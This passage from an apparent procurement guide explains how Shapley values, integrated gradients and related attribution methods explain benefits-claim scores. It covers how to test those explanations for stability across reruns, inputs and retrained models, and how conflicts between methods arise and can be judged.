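Most models cannot run with a blank input, so the software must fill in a value for each missing one. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists the three most popular ways to do this. The software can use a fixed reference value, as in the worked example. It can draw values from the whole dataset, which gives "marginal" Shapley values. Or it can draw them only from cases that match the claimant on the inputs already in place, which gives "conditional" Shapley values.

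Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional way, then simplified it for computation. If the inputs are independent, the software can draw values for absent inputs from the data as a whole. If the model is also linear, the software can replace each absent input with its average. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a benefits model, in which age, work history, household size and income are correlated. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for the conditional version, warns that marginal values can mislead when inputs depend strongly on one another, partly because computing them involves running the model on implausible combinations of inputs. The calculation might, for example, give a 19-year-old claimant the work history of a 60-year-old man. The model's output for such a person has little practical meaning, because the training data included no one like him.

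Conditional values have a different fault in that they can credit a fact the model never uses. Suppose the agency also records whether a claimant lives in temporary housing, T, but the model doesn't use it. Half of past claimants had changed address, and they were exactly the ones in temporary housing. Neither fact is related to missed reports or income changes. The address term, 0.2A, averages 0.1 over past claims and is 0.2 for this claimant, which is 0.1 above average. Marginal Shapley values attribute all of that 0.1 to the address change and none to temporary housing. Conditional values attribute 0.05 to each, because each fact can be inferred from the other.

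Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a real model. They trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes. The model ignored seven of its ten inputs, but the conditional method still gave credit to those seven. They also showed that if each of a person's values is unique in the data, as an income recorded to the penny might be, and the software looks for exact matches, every input gets the same credit whatever the model does. Treating similar values as matches helps, but someone then has to decide how similar they must be.

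Researchers still disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional Shapley values. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues prefer marginal values for almost every purpose, because using conditional values confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, favor conditional values and offer better ways to approximate them. How all the inputs vary together is typically unknown (*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026), so conditional values also require an estimate of it, and errors in that estimate lead to errors in the explanation.

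A method that credits an unused input seems the worse choice for a claimant who is entitled to know what the agency applied to her data. An auditor might find the shared credit useful as a sign that one fact stands in for another, although she could measure the correlation directly. Both need to know which version of the explanation they have.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of simple calculations, can have far too many inputs to calculate Shapley values. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. For these models, vendors often use the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes when each input changes slightly. Software can calculate the gradient for all inputs in one pass back through the network.

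The gradient describes the model only at the case being explained, where the output may have stopped changing. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the attribution is zero, although the input accounts for the entire output.

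Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a reference case and moves towards the actual case in a straight line, averaging the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here x is the case, x′ is the reference, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the case. The contributions add up to the difference between the two outputs. The software takes a limited number of steps, so their total is approximate. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, and they advise developers to check the total and add steps if it doesn't match the difference closely enough. A buyer can do the same check with the contributions and the two model outputs.

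On the invented score, the plain gradients at the claim are 0.6 for M, 0.5 for I and 0.2 for A, which add up to more than the score. Integrated gradients from the all-zero reference avoids this. At a point α along the line, the gradient is 0.1 + 0.5α for M and 0.5α for I, which average 0.35 and 0.25 over the whole line. With 0.2 for A, these match the Shapley values. But to compute them, the software has to run the formula on impossible claimants, such as one with half a missed report, half an income change and half an address change.

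Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree for this formula, but they can differ for others. For example, a score might equal the smaller of two inputs, with values of 1 and 3 and a reference of 0 for both. Integrated gradients then gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

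"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a reference that gives an output near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. The paper uses one to explain a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, and the attributions picked out what seemed to be lesions. But the formula multiplies each input's average gradient by the difference between that input's value in the case and in the reference. A black pixel therefore gets no credit, even if the network is responding to a dark patch. Benefits data has no natural equivalent of a black image, because an income of zero is meaningful information about a claimant and an age of zero is absurd.

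Integrated gradients also has uniqueness theorems. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims, and proves four new results. All of these theorems concern methods that already have a reference case, so none helps a buyer choose a reference case. Integrated gradients also needs a model with gradients, which rules out tree models like Rotterdam's.

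### Questions to put to the vendor

Sarpong and Commey argue that no feature attribution is free of assumptions, and in July 2026 they proposed a ten-item checklist for reporting them. They wrote it for research studies and say it is not an agreed standard, but it adapts easily to procurement. The table lists each item as a question, with the answer for the Shapley values that gave the missed report as the main reason.

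| Question for the vendor | Answer for the invented score |
|---|---|
| Which model and which output does the attribution explain? | The formula above; the score before any threshold |
| What counts as one input, and does the display round, group or hide any numbers? | Three yes-or-no facts; the display shows every number |
| What is the reference case? | A claimant with none of the three facts |
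| What does the software put in place of an absent input? | The reference claimant's value, 0 |
| Which combinations, orders or path does it use? | All six orders |
| Which mathematical properties does the method guarantee? | Contributions add up to 0.8; unused inputs get zero |
| How many samples or steps does it take, and how large is the error? | No sampling; the result is exact |
| Does the attribution change if someone scrambles the model or its training data? | Yes; setting the 0.5 to zero cuts M to 0.10 and I to zero |
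| What measurements show that it is faithful and stable? | None yet |
| Which known failures could affect this use? | It hides the joint effect of M and I, and another reference changes the main reason |

A vendor that answers only "we use SHAP" leaves out most of this information, including the reference case, the treatment of absent inputs and the number of samples. A full answer can be short; Sarpong and Commey complete the checklist in one paragraph for a credit-risk model with 14 inputs. They state that the software used exact TreeSHAP with 1,000 training cases as the reference, and they report a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio.

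The checklist covers the reference case but not why it was chosen. A buyer should ask who chose it and have the vendor explain a sample of cases again using another reasonable reference. If the main reasons change, the agency must choose which comparison to use in its notices, and each notice should state it in plain words, such as "compared with a claim with no missed reports or changes".

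## Testing whether the explanation stays the same

The checklist includes asking the vendor to show that its explanations are stable. An agency can test this with the explanation software and a few hundred past claims, without knowing the correct explanation. It should first recompute explanations for unchanged claims, because any random noise it finds there will also appear when it alters a claim or retrains the model.

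### Recomputing the same explanation

The tester runs the explanation several times on the same claim, with the same model and settings, changing only the random seed. A seed is the number that starts the software's random choices. The numbers from LIME and KernelSHAP will vary, but exact TreeSHAP should give the same numbers every time.

The simplest measure is the spread of each input's number across the runs, usually its standard deviation. But people mostly read explanations as ranked lists, so the tester should also measure how much the order changes. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) does this for LIME by averaging the rank correlation over every pair of runs:

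consistency = 2 / [R(R − 1)] × Σ ρ(a, b)

R is the number of runs, and ρ(a, b) is the rank correlation between runs a and b. The correlation is 1 if the two runs put the inputs in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. For notices that list only a few reasons, the overlap of the top inputs is easier to interpret. It is the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two top-three lists that share two inputs have an overlap of 2/4, or 0.5.

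Even a small spread between runs can change the order in which an explanation ranks the inputs. Suppose a change of address has a true weight of 0.20 and a missed appointment 0.17, and the software estimates each from 1,000 samples with an independent standard error of 0.03. The true difference is 0.03, but the estimated difference has a standard error of √(0.03² + 0.03²), or about 0.042, so the software will put the two inputs in the wrong order in about 24% of runs. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so using 16,000 samples reduces each one to 0.0075, and the order is then wrong in only about 0.2% of runs.

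The closer the weights are, the more samples it takes to rank them reliably. If the true weights were 0.18 and 0.17, even 16,000 samples would give the wrong order about 17% of the time, and reporting a tie would be more honest. Rerunning one claim a few times can miss the problem. In the original example, five runs of 1,000 samples each would all agree on the order about a quarter of the time, so the agency should test many claims.

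Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran this test on four public datasets. They explained each case five times and compared all ten pairs of runs. The least stable results came from a credit dataset with 9,000 test borrowers and ten inputs. The software could run all 1,024 combinations of those inputs, so the variation came mainly from which 100 past borrowers it used to fill in absent inputs. For a neural network, the top three inputs differed in 49% of the pairs, and the most important input in 43%. On a smaller German credit dataset, the most important input differed in only 4% of pairs.

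A confident prediction can have an unstable explanation. The model gave one German applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, but no input appeared among his top three in more than three of the five runs. His case was unusual, since the median applicant had three inputs that made the top three in at least four runs.

Whether explanations appear stable can depend on the measure used. When Hwang and colleagues measured the overall numerical distance between explanations, almost no pair exceeded the level expected from a random reference model, even where the top three inputs often changed. A vendor could report that distance truthfully and still leave the buyer thinking the reasons were stable.

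The explanations became more consistent with more computing. When the researchers used 1,600 past borrowers instead of 100, the share of pairs with different top-three inputs fell from 49% to 19%. Explaining all 9,000 borrowers once with the smaller sample took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each. If the time grows in proportion to the sample, the larger one would take under three minutes per borrower. That may be too slow for every claim in a large caseload, but it is practical for a claimant who has appealed.

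Some ways of making the numbers repeatable do not make them more accurate. A vendor can fix the seed, but then every run repeats the same sampling error. It can also use a method called K-Means to replace the past cases with a small set of typical ones. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs. But for a decision tree on the large credit dataset, the top three inputs differed from those calculated with all the training cases in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples. The tester should therefore vary the seed and compare a sample of the vendor's explanations with ones calculated from far more data.

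*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's measure of fit stayed nearly constant across conditions in which its attributions changed, so checking the fit is no substitute for rerunning LIME. The study also measured how much the explanations varied between seeds before attributing any change to another cause, which is a sensible precaution for the tests that follow.

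### Changing the input slightly

The tester next makes a change that should not matter, such as adding a pound to the claimant's income. If the score stays almost the same, the explanation should too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure this with a local Lipschitz estimate, which compares the change in the explanation with the change in the input:

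L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

Here x is the case, x′ is a neighbouring case, and e is the list of attributions. The double bars denote distance, and ε sets how far away a neighbour can be. The estimate uses the worst neighbour, so a high value means that some small change to the case changes the explanation a lot. No value counts as a pass, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the estimate only to compare methods. The formula does not include the score, so a tester should discard any neighbour whose score differs noticeably from that of x.

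Sampling noise can dominate this estimate. In the example with two inputs and 1,000 samples, two runs on the same claim typically differ by about 0.06 in total. Noise alone then gives a ratio of about 0.6 for a neighbour 0.1 away and about 6 for one 0.01 away. Before comparing neighbours, the agency should therefore use enough samples that repeated runs on the same claim give nearly the same explanation.

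Many facts in a benefits claim, such as the number of missed appointments, cannot change by a tiny amount. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had the same problem with data from COMPAS, the reoffending tool in Loomis's case, so they searched about 600 real cases for the similar pair whose explanations differed most. An agency can likewise compare the explanations for past claims that are nearly identical.

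Their other experiments covered standard tabular datasets, handwritten digits and photographs. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a simple linear classifier, but their explanations for a small neural network varied considerably between similar inputs. An almost invisible change to one photograph of a dog moved the network's confidence in the breed from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet a gradient-based explanation highlighted very different pixels. LIME and similar methods were generally less stable than gradient methods, although some of that difference may be sampling noise.

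Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, had already shown the problem on a larger set of photographs. They took 512 that a network classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered every pixel by a small, fixed amount. The predicted label stayed the same, but with all three explanation methods they tested, including integrated gradients, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000. Changes designed to disrupt the explanation altered it even more. They attribute the fragility partly to the very large number of inputs in an image, so explanations of a benefits model with 15 inputs may be much less fragile.

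More recent work suggests that explanations of tabular models can also be unstable. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) compared explanation methods on the same neural network for a bank dataset and a home-loan dataset. The average robustness scores of LIME and SHAP were below 0.50, the paper's threshold for high instability, and well below the score of a method that works back through the network.

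### When the explanation ought to change

One reply is that an explanation should change if the model's behaviour near the case changes. Ghorbani and colleagues make this point about their own results, noting that the gradients were correct before and after they altered the pixels and that the network itself was fragile.

A benefits model can also give the same score for different reasons. Suppose a model starts every claim at 0.31. If the claimant moved home less than 12 months ago, it adds 0.32 for a missed appointment and nothing for irregular earnings. If she moved earlier, it adds 0.32 for irregular earnings and nothing for a missed appointment. A claimant with both a missed appointment and irregular earnings scores 0.63 either way.

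| Last moved | Score | Score without the missed appointment | Score without the irregular earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months ago | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 12 months ago | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

If a model bases its decision on the appointment in one month and on earnings in the next, the explanation should change too, because one that stayed the same would be wrong for at least one of those months. Models made of decision trees are prone to such changes because the answer to one question decides which questions come next.

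The table also shows how to tell whether the explanations for two neighbouring claims differ because the model behaves differently on them or because the explanation method is faulty. The tester makes the same changes to both claims and runs the model on the changed versions. If the effects on the score differ in the same way as the explanations, the model behaves differently on the two claims. If the effects are the same, the explanation method is at fault. Removing one fact at a time can miss joint effects, so the tester should also remove the main facts in pairs.

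Taking more samples removes the part of this instability that comes from noise, and the jump in the table involves no approximation. Leonelli (2026) is therefore too sweeping in arguing, in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, that the instability is a structural consequence of approximating a complex model with a simpler one and can't be corrected in particular methods. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves that if a model's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the inputs, its exact Shapley values change by at most 2√d × L for each unit, where d is the number of inputs. A smooth model therefore limits how unstable its explanations can be, though the limit is loose, at about 8L for 15 inputs and 35L for Rotterdam's 315.

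Whether an explanation should be more stable than its model depends on what the explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that someone debugging a model should see every influence, including erratic ones, but someone trying to understand the wider phenomenon needs an explanation that ignores the erratic ones. A claimant's notice seems closer to the first case. She is entitled to know the procedure the agency actually applied, and if the agency's reasons depend on whether she moved 11 or 12 months ago, she might want to challenge that.

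Vendors can also make an explanation more stable by averaging over a wider neighbourhood. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows that the instability of a smoothed gradient method and a variant of LIME is at most the model's steepest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the width of the neighbourhood. Doubling the width halves this limit, but it also brings in claimants less like the one whose decision is being explained. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) gives a further reason not to choose a method for its stability alone. It tested three methods on readable models whose correct attributions were known, and LIME was both the least stable and the most accurate.

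### Retraining or replacing the model

The last test is to change the model. Many models can predict about equally well while working differently, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose that in past claims, address and landlord always changed together. One model might add 0.3 to the score for a change of address and ignore the landlord, while an otherwise identical model does the reverse. Both models give each past claimant the same score, but perfect explanations of the two models would contain different reasons.

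The tester trains several models on the same data, keeps those that predict about as well as the original, and compares their explanations for claims that they score nearly the same. As with reruns, the tester can use rank correlation and the overlap of the top inputs to measure how closely the explanations agree.

More computation cannot fix this kind of instability, and can make it more obvious. Suppose the true weights of an address change and a missed appointment are 0.20 and 0.17 in one model, but 0.15 and 0.22 in its replacement. The standard errors are the same as before.

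| Comparison | Different order with 1,000 samples | Different order with 16,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs on the first model | 36% | 0.5% |
| One run on each model | 73% | 99.8% |

The extra samples remove the noise that sometimes made the two models appear to agree. The same arithmetic applies when one model treats two neighbouring claims differently.

To study this effect, Thackshanaramana trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, three times each, in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (March 2026), and kept the test cases to which all five kinds gave the same label. In 35.4% of the resulting 93,510 comparisons of SHAP explanations, the rank correlation was below 0.5. On 20 of the datasets, the models differed on at least one of the top three inputs in about 77% of comparisons. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models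 and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

On the COMPAS data, the main reason for rating defendants high-risk was prior convictions in one tree-based model and age in the logistic regression. On census data, sex was among the top three inputs for predicting income in the logistic regression but not in the tree-based model. An auditor looking for discrimination in a list of top inputs could therefore reach different conclusions about two models that gave the same people the same labels.

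The 35.4% figure probably overstates the problem for models that really are equivalent. Two models could agree on a label with scores of 0.51 and 0.95, and their explanations would then have to account for different scores. The logistic regression was also less accurate on average, at 79% against 82% to 83% for the others, and the study used different versions of SHAP for the two kinds of model. When Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison with LIME on five datasets, the gap between the averages shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. The study is a preprint by a single author, and it provides stronger evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

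Retraining the same kind of model can also change the reasons given for a decision. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, reports unstable rankings of inputs in 68% of 77 public datasets. These rankings measure each input's importance over all cases, so the rate for individual explanations could be higher or lower. The paper also proves that when inputs are interchangeable, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of inputs. If one good model relies more on income and another relies more on the debt-to-income ratio, a faithful ranking must put a different input first for each. The ranking can stay the same only if it misdescribes one of the models or leaves the two inputs unordered.

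Thackshanaramana, by contrast, found a perfect correlation between the explanations of XGBoost models (a common type of gradient boosting machine) that differed only in their seeds. This is probably because the study used XGBoost's default settings, which involve no random sampling, so a new seed may rebuild the same model. A buyer should check that the retrained models in a vendor's test differ. Perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee stable explanations either. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) compared sets of 100 text classifiers that all scored 100% on their tests, and found that the stability of their explanations depended on the task and the wording.

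If an explanation fails this test, the agency should not treat it as a finding about claimants in general. If a model that predicts equally well ignores changes of address, the agency has little basis for telling its staff that people who move often are a higher risk. The explanation can still be correct for the model in use. That matters to the woman whose claim the agency refused, because one particular model scored her and the legal question is what that model did with her data.

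Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting interchangeable inputs as tied. They say the averaging brings the rate of reversed rankings below 1%. This creates a new problem for a claimant's notice, because all but one of those models had no part in her score. The agency can avoid the problem by selecting claims on the models' average score. The average of the models' Shapley values is then exactly the Shapley value of that average score, provided that every calculation uses the same reference case.

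An agency that uses a single model can still find out which explanations depend most on its choice of model. Thackshanaramana averages the rank correlations between several models' explanations of one case. When the average for four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the average was below 0.5. These cut-offs came from the same data as the results, so an agency would need to check them on its own claims. The agency should also keep every version of the model it has used. If it retrains the model before a claimant appeals, an explanation from the new version may give reasons that had nothing to do with her selection.

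## Comparing explanations that contradict one another

Two methods can give conflicting accounts of the same output, even if the agency explains the right version of the model and takes enough samples to remove the noise. Researchers call this "disagreement". In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022, final version 2024), Krishna, Han and colleagues studied how often it happens and what people do about it.

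### What counts as a conflict

Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their work at three US technology and financial services companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict.

Twenty-one of them considered the top five to ten inputs the most important information in an explanation, so they saw a conflict when two methods listed different ones. Nineteen also checked whether each input raised or lowered the output, 18 checked the order of the top inputs, and 16 checked the relative order of particular inputs, such as salary and credit score. They did not compare the numbers, and 24 thought that values from different methods were not comparable, since LIME gives the multipliers of a fitted sum and SHAP gives shares of an output.

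Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare T₁ and T₂, the sets of the k largest inputs in two explanations, ignoring sign when ranking:

feature agreement = |T₁ ∩ T₂| / k

rank agreement = |{i in T₁ ∩ T₂ with the same rank in both}| / k

sign agreement = |{i in T₁ ∩ T₂ with the same sign in both}| / k

signed rank agreement = |{i in T₁ ∩ T₂ with the same rank and sign in both}| / k

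The other two compare the order of any n inputs that the user cares about:

rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

pairwise rank agreement = (number of pairs in the same order) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Here d is the difference between an input's two ranks, and this form of the correlation assumes no ties. On all six measures, a lower value means more disagreement.

The three earlier explanations of the invented score order its facts differently: report, income, address (Shapley values, all-zero reference); address, report, income (each fact added alone); and income, address, report (Shapley values, reference with a missed report). Every pair of these explanations gets the same results:

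| Measure | Value for every pair |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement, top two | 1/2 |
| Rank agreement, top two | 0 |
| Sign agreement, top two | 1/2 |
| Signed rank agreement, top two | 0 |
| Rank correlation, all three facts | −0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement, all three facts | 1/3 |

Three rankings cannot have an average correlation below −0.5, so these explanations conflict as much as three explanations can. The feature agreement of 1/2 is also the lowest possible value, because two lists of two facts drawn from three must share at least one. A buyer could mistake 1/2 for moderate agreement, so anyone given an agreement figure should ask what value two random lists would get.

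### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on tables, text and images: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, integrated gradients, gradient times input (which multiplies each gradient by the input's value) and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients at points around the case). They raised the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, so sampling noise probably accounts for little of the disagreement they found.

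The tabular data covered 4,937 defendants from the COMPAS dataset, with seven inputs each, and 1,000 German credit applicants, with 20 inputs each. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Feature agreement, the share of top inputs that two methods have in common, looked better, but the researchers compared the top five of seven inputs. Any two such lists must share at least three inputs, and random lists would score 0.71 on average.

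The plain gradient consistently matched SmoothGrad closely, and gradient times input consistently matched integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. This is probably because only gradient times input and integrated gradients take account of the input's value. A claimant's income could have a steep gradient and still contribute nothing if it equals the reference income.

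Disagreement was similar or greater for the German data than for COMPAS, and for neural networks than for logistic regressions. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more inputs and more complex models make conflicts more likely. Their follow-up only partly supports the point about inputs. Overall disagreement did not rise drastically on datasets with up to 128 inputs, but at 128 inputs LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods.

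For text, the researchers compared explanations of a neural network that sorted news sentences into four topics. For the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. LIME's rank correlation with other methods was about 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was about 0.2 to 0.4.

The results on 1,449 photographs were very different. LIME and KernelSHAP scored regions outlined in the dataset and agreed closely, with a feature agreement of 0.95, a rank agreement of 0.85 and a rank correlation of 0.90. The gradient methods scored individual pixels, and the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues think the size of the units scored may matter. But the experiment changed the methods and the units together, so it cannot show how much of the agreement came from using regions.

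### How practitioners choose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues then ran an online study with 25 people, of whom 13 were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers and 12 were data scientists or machine-learning engineers in industry. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network and said how far the explanations in each pair agreed. In 68% of the answers, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers picked the examples, and the paper's main text and appendix describe the selection differently, so this figure is not an estimate of how often methods conflict.

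Participants who saw a conflict then said which explanation they would rely on. They answered "it depends" 38% of the time. They favoured KernelSHAP most, choosing it in 66.7% of the conflicts that involved it.

Most of the participants' reasons concerned the method's reputation. The most common reason for choosing either KernelSHAP or LIME was that it suits tabular data, and 86% of the reasons for preferring integrated gradients were that its paper was better. More than half of the reasons for choosing SmoothGrad, however, concerned the explanation shown, such as the directions of its attributions matching the participant's intuition. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations. If a model has learned something absurd, a person who chooses this way will reject an accurate explanation of it because it looks wrong.

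The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of participants used ad hoc rules or did not know how to resolve disagreements between explanations. This was 12 of the 14 people who said they met such disagreements at work. Some did mention trying to measure fidelity. The sample is small and contains no caseworkers, but the participants had technical training, and most caseworkers would have even less basis for choosing between explanations.

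### Whether one explanation must be wrong

When explanations conflict, it is natural to think that at least one of them is false. Krishna and colleagues reason this way when they suggest that complex models lead different methods to produce different false explanations. Sarpong and Commey disagree, arguing that the question of which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed because it amounts to asking which mathematical properties one prefers.

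Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, support the second view by tracing disagreement between attributions to two choices. One is how the method fills in absent inputs when inputs are correlated. The other is how much of a joint effect it credits to each input. A "pure" effect is what an input adds on its own, a "full" effect is what the output loses when only that input is removed, and a "partial" effect is the Shapley value. For the invented score, with the all-zero reference, they are:

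| Effect | Missed report | Income change | Address change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Partial | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Full | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The three calculations differ only on the two facts that act together. Herbinger and colleagues use this pattern to find groups of cases within which the methods agree. Among claimants whose income changed, the invented score is 0.1 + 0.6M + 0.2A, so all three calculations give 0.60 to the missed report and 0.20 to the address change. The statement "If your income changed, missing a report adds 0.6" is true of the model whichever method is used, as long as the comparison is with someone who missed no report. A model with many joint effects would need many such groups, and the researchers accept that too many would make the result hard to interpret.

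*XALIGN* (2026) likewise treats disagreement as a way to learn about the model. A data scientist who finds a gap between the pure and full effects has good reason to look for a joint effect.

Two explanations can both be true even when they give the same factor opposite signs. One data scientist in the interviews had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and called this a clear disagreement. But suppose a model gives higher scores to higher incomes, and an applicant earns £30,000. Her income counts in her favour compared with an average applicant on £25,000, and against her compared with an average successful applicant on £40,000.

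Explanations can also conflict because of software errors or poor sampling, even when they answer the same question. Herbinger and colleagues leave out these causes by defining disagreement as arising only from the two choices. A tester can look for such faults by giving both methods the same output, reference case and treatment of absent inputs. If the model has no joint effects, Shapley values should then match the effects of changing one input at a time, and any remaining difference points to a fault.

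The recipient also rarely sees which question the explanation answers. A letter that gives "change of address" as the main reason does not mention that this holds only when each fact is added to an otherwise blank claim. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that a list of inputs can mean either that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. The recipient can therefore draw a false conclusion from a letter whose arithmetic is correct.

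### Averaging the methods

Some researchers propose combining the conflicting explanations into one. For the invented score, the result depends on how the agency combines them:

| Way of combining the three explanations | Missed report | Income change | Address change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the numbers | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | Income change |
| Scale each explanation to add up to 1, then average | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Address change |
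| Average the ranks | 2 | 2 | 2 | None |

The ranks tie because two of the three explanations put the missed report above the income change, two put the income change above the address change, and two put the address change above the missed report. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) discusses this problem, which the Marquis de Condorcet described for majority voting in 1785. If the agency gives any one of the three methods slightly more weight, that method's main reason ranks first.

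Recent proposals scale and weight explanations more carefully, but they still involve choices. *WISCA* (2025) combines local with global explanations, and divides the local values by the number of cases so that they do not dominate simply because there are more of them. Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, weight the methods by several quality scores at once, including faithfulness, stability and complexity, but someone still has to decide how much each score matters.

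Combining explanations does not guarantee a better one. *Beyond single-model XAI* combined three explanations from different models and found that the result was about as robust as the average of the three, so anyone who knew which was the most robust would have done better to use that one alone.

Averaging makes sense when the explanations estimate the same quantity, as when Caraker and colleagues average one method's attributions over many retrained models. They show that, for a given number of models, no averaging method that correctly leaves interchangeable inputs tied orders the remaining inputs more reliably than a simple average. But averaging reduces only random error. If a method consistently overstates the less important of two inputs by more than the true gap between them, it will put them in the wrong order however many models the agency trains. When the methods measure different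 things, there is no common quantity to estimate, so the 0.40 for the address change in the table is not the effect of anything that could happen to the claimant.

### Choosing by a faithfulness score

The agency could instead measure each explanation's faithfulness and keep the best one. Shanklin and colleagues examined eight such measures and proved that even three well-known ones can disagree about which of two explanations is better. Two of these are easy to apply to the invented score. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the facts named in the explanation are removed, so a larger fall is better. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only those facts are kept, so a smaller fall is better.

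| Test on an explanation that names one fact | Missed report | Income change | Address change | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, all-zero reference | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Missed report |
| Sufficiency, all-zero reference | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Address change |
| Comprehensiveness, reference with a missed report | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Income change |

Each of the three conflicting reasons scores best on one test. The last row differs from the first only in the values that replace the removed facts. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of these values strongly affects how attribution methods rank on two widely used tests, which remove or restore inputs in order of importance. A score that uses the same reference values as one of the explanations will tend to be better for that explanation.

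*XAI-Units* (2025) adds that these scores usually show only roughly how one method compares with others, because nobody knows the true attributions. A high score also may not mean that an explanation helps the reader. For image models, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that every faithfulness score it tested poorly predicted how useful explanations were in practice.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness still has meaning, because all eight scores test whether an explanation's claim matches the model's behaviour. But they say this general standard does not specify what the explanation claims. Once an agency states that claim exactly, a score can test it.

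### Fixing the question first

Krishna and colleagues recommend defining the goal of an explanation and then picking the method that best meets it. Shanklin and colleagues test how well this works for American credit notices, using a procedure proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. The procedure groups related inputs into factors, calculates Shapley values against the profile of an approved applicant, and names the factors with the largest values. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its circulars on complex models in 2025, but the rule they interpreted remains.

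The notice must explain why the lender refused the applicant when it would have approved others, and help her see where she fell short. Both requirements are reasons to compare her with someone who only just qualified. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, although its published example uses a generally more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each input.

The purpose of an explanation does not settle how to treat joint effects. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation gives credit history and card use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names the late payments and the enquiries. If the card-use figure is wrong, correcting it alone would take 4 off the score, more than correcting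 either named factor, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

The obvious alternative, naming the factor whose correction would help most, can also fail. Suppose the model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this method attributes none of the penalty to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues therefore offer no general rule and ask a lender that uses the Shapley ranking to justify its treatment of joint effects.

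### One reason in a refusal letter

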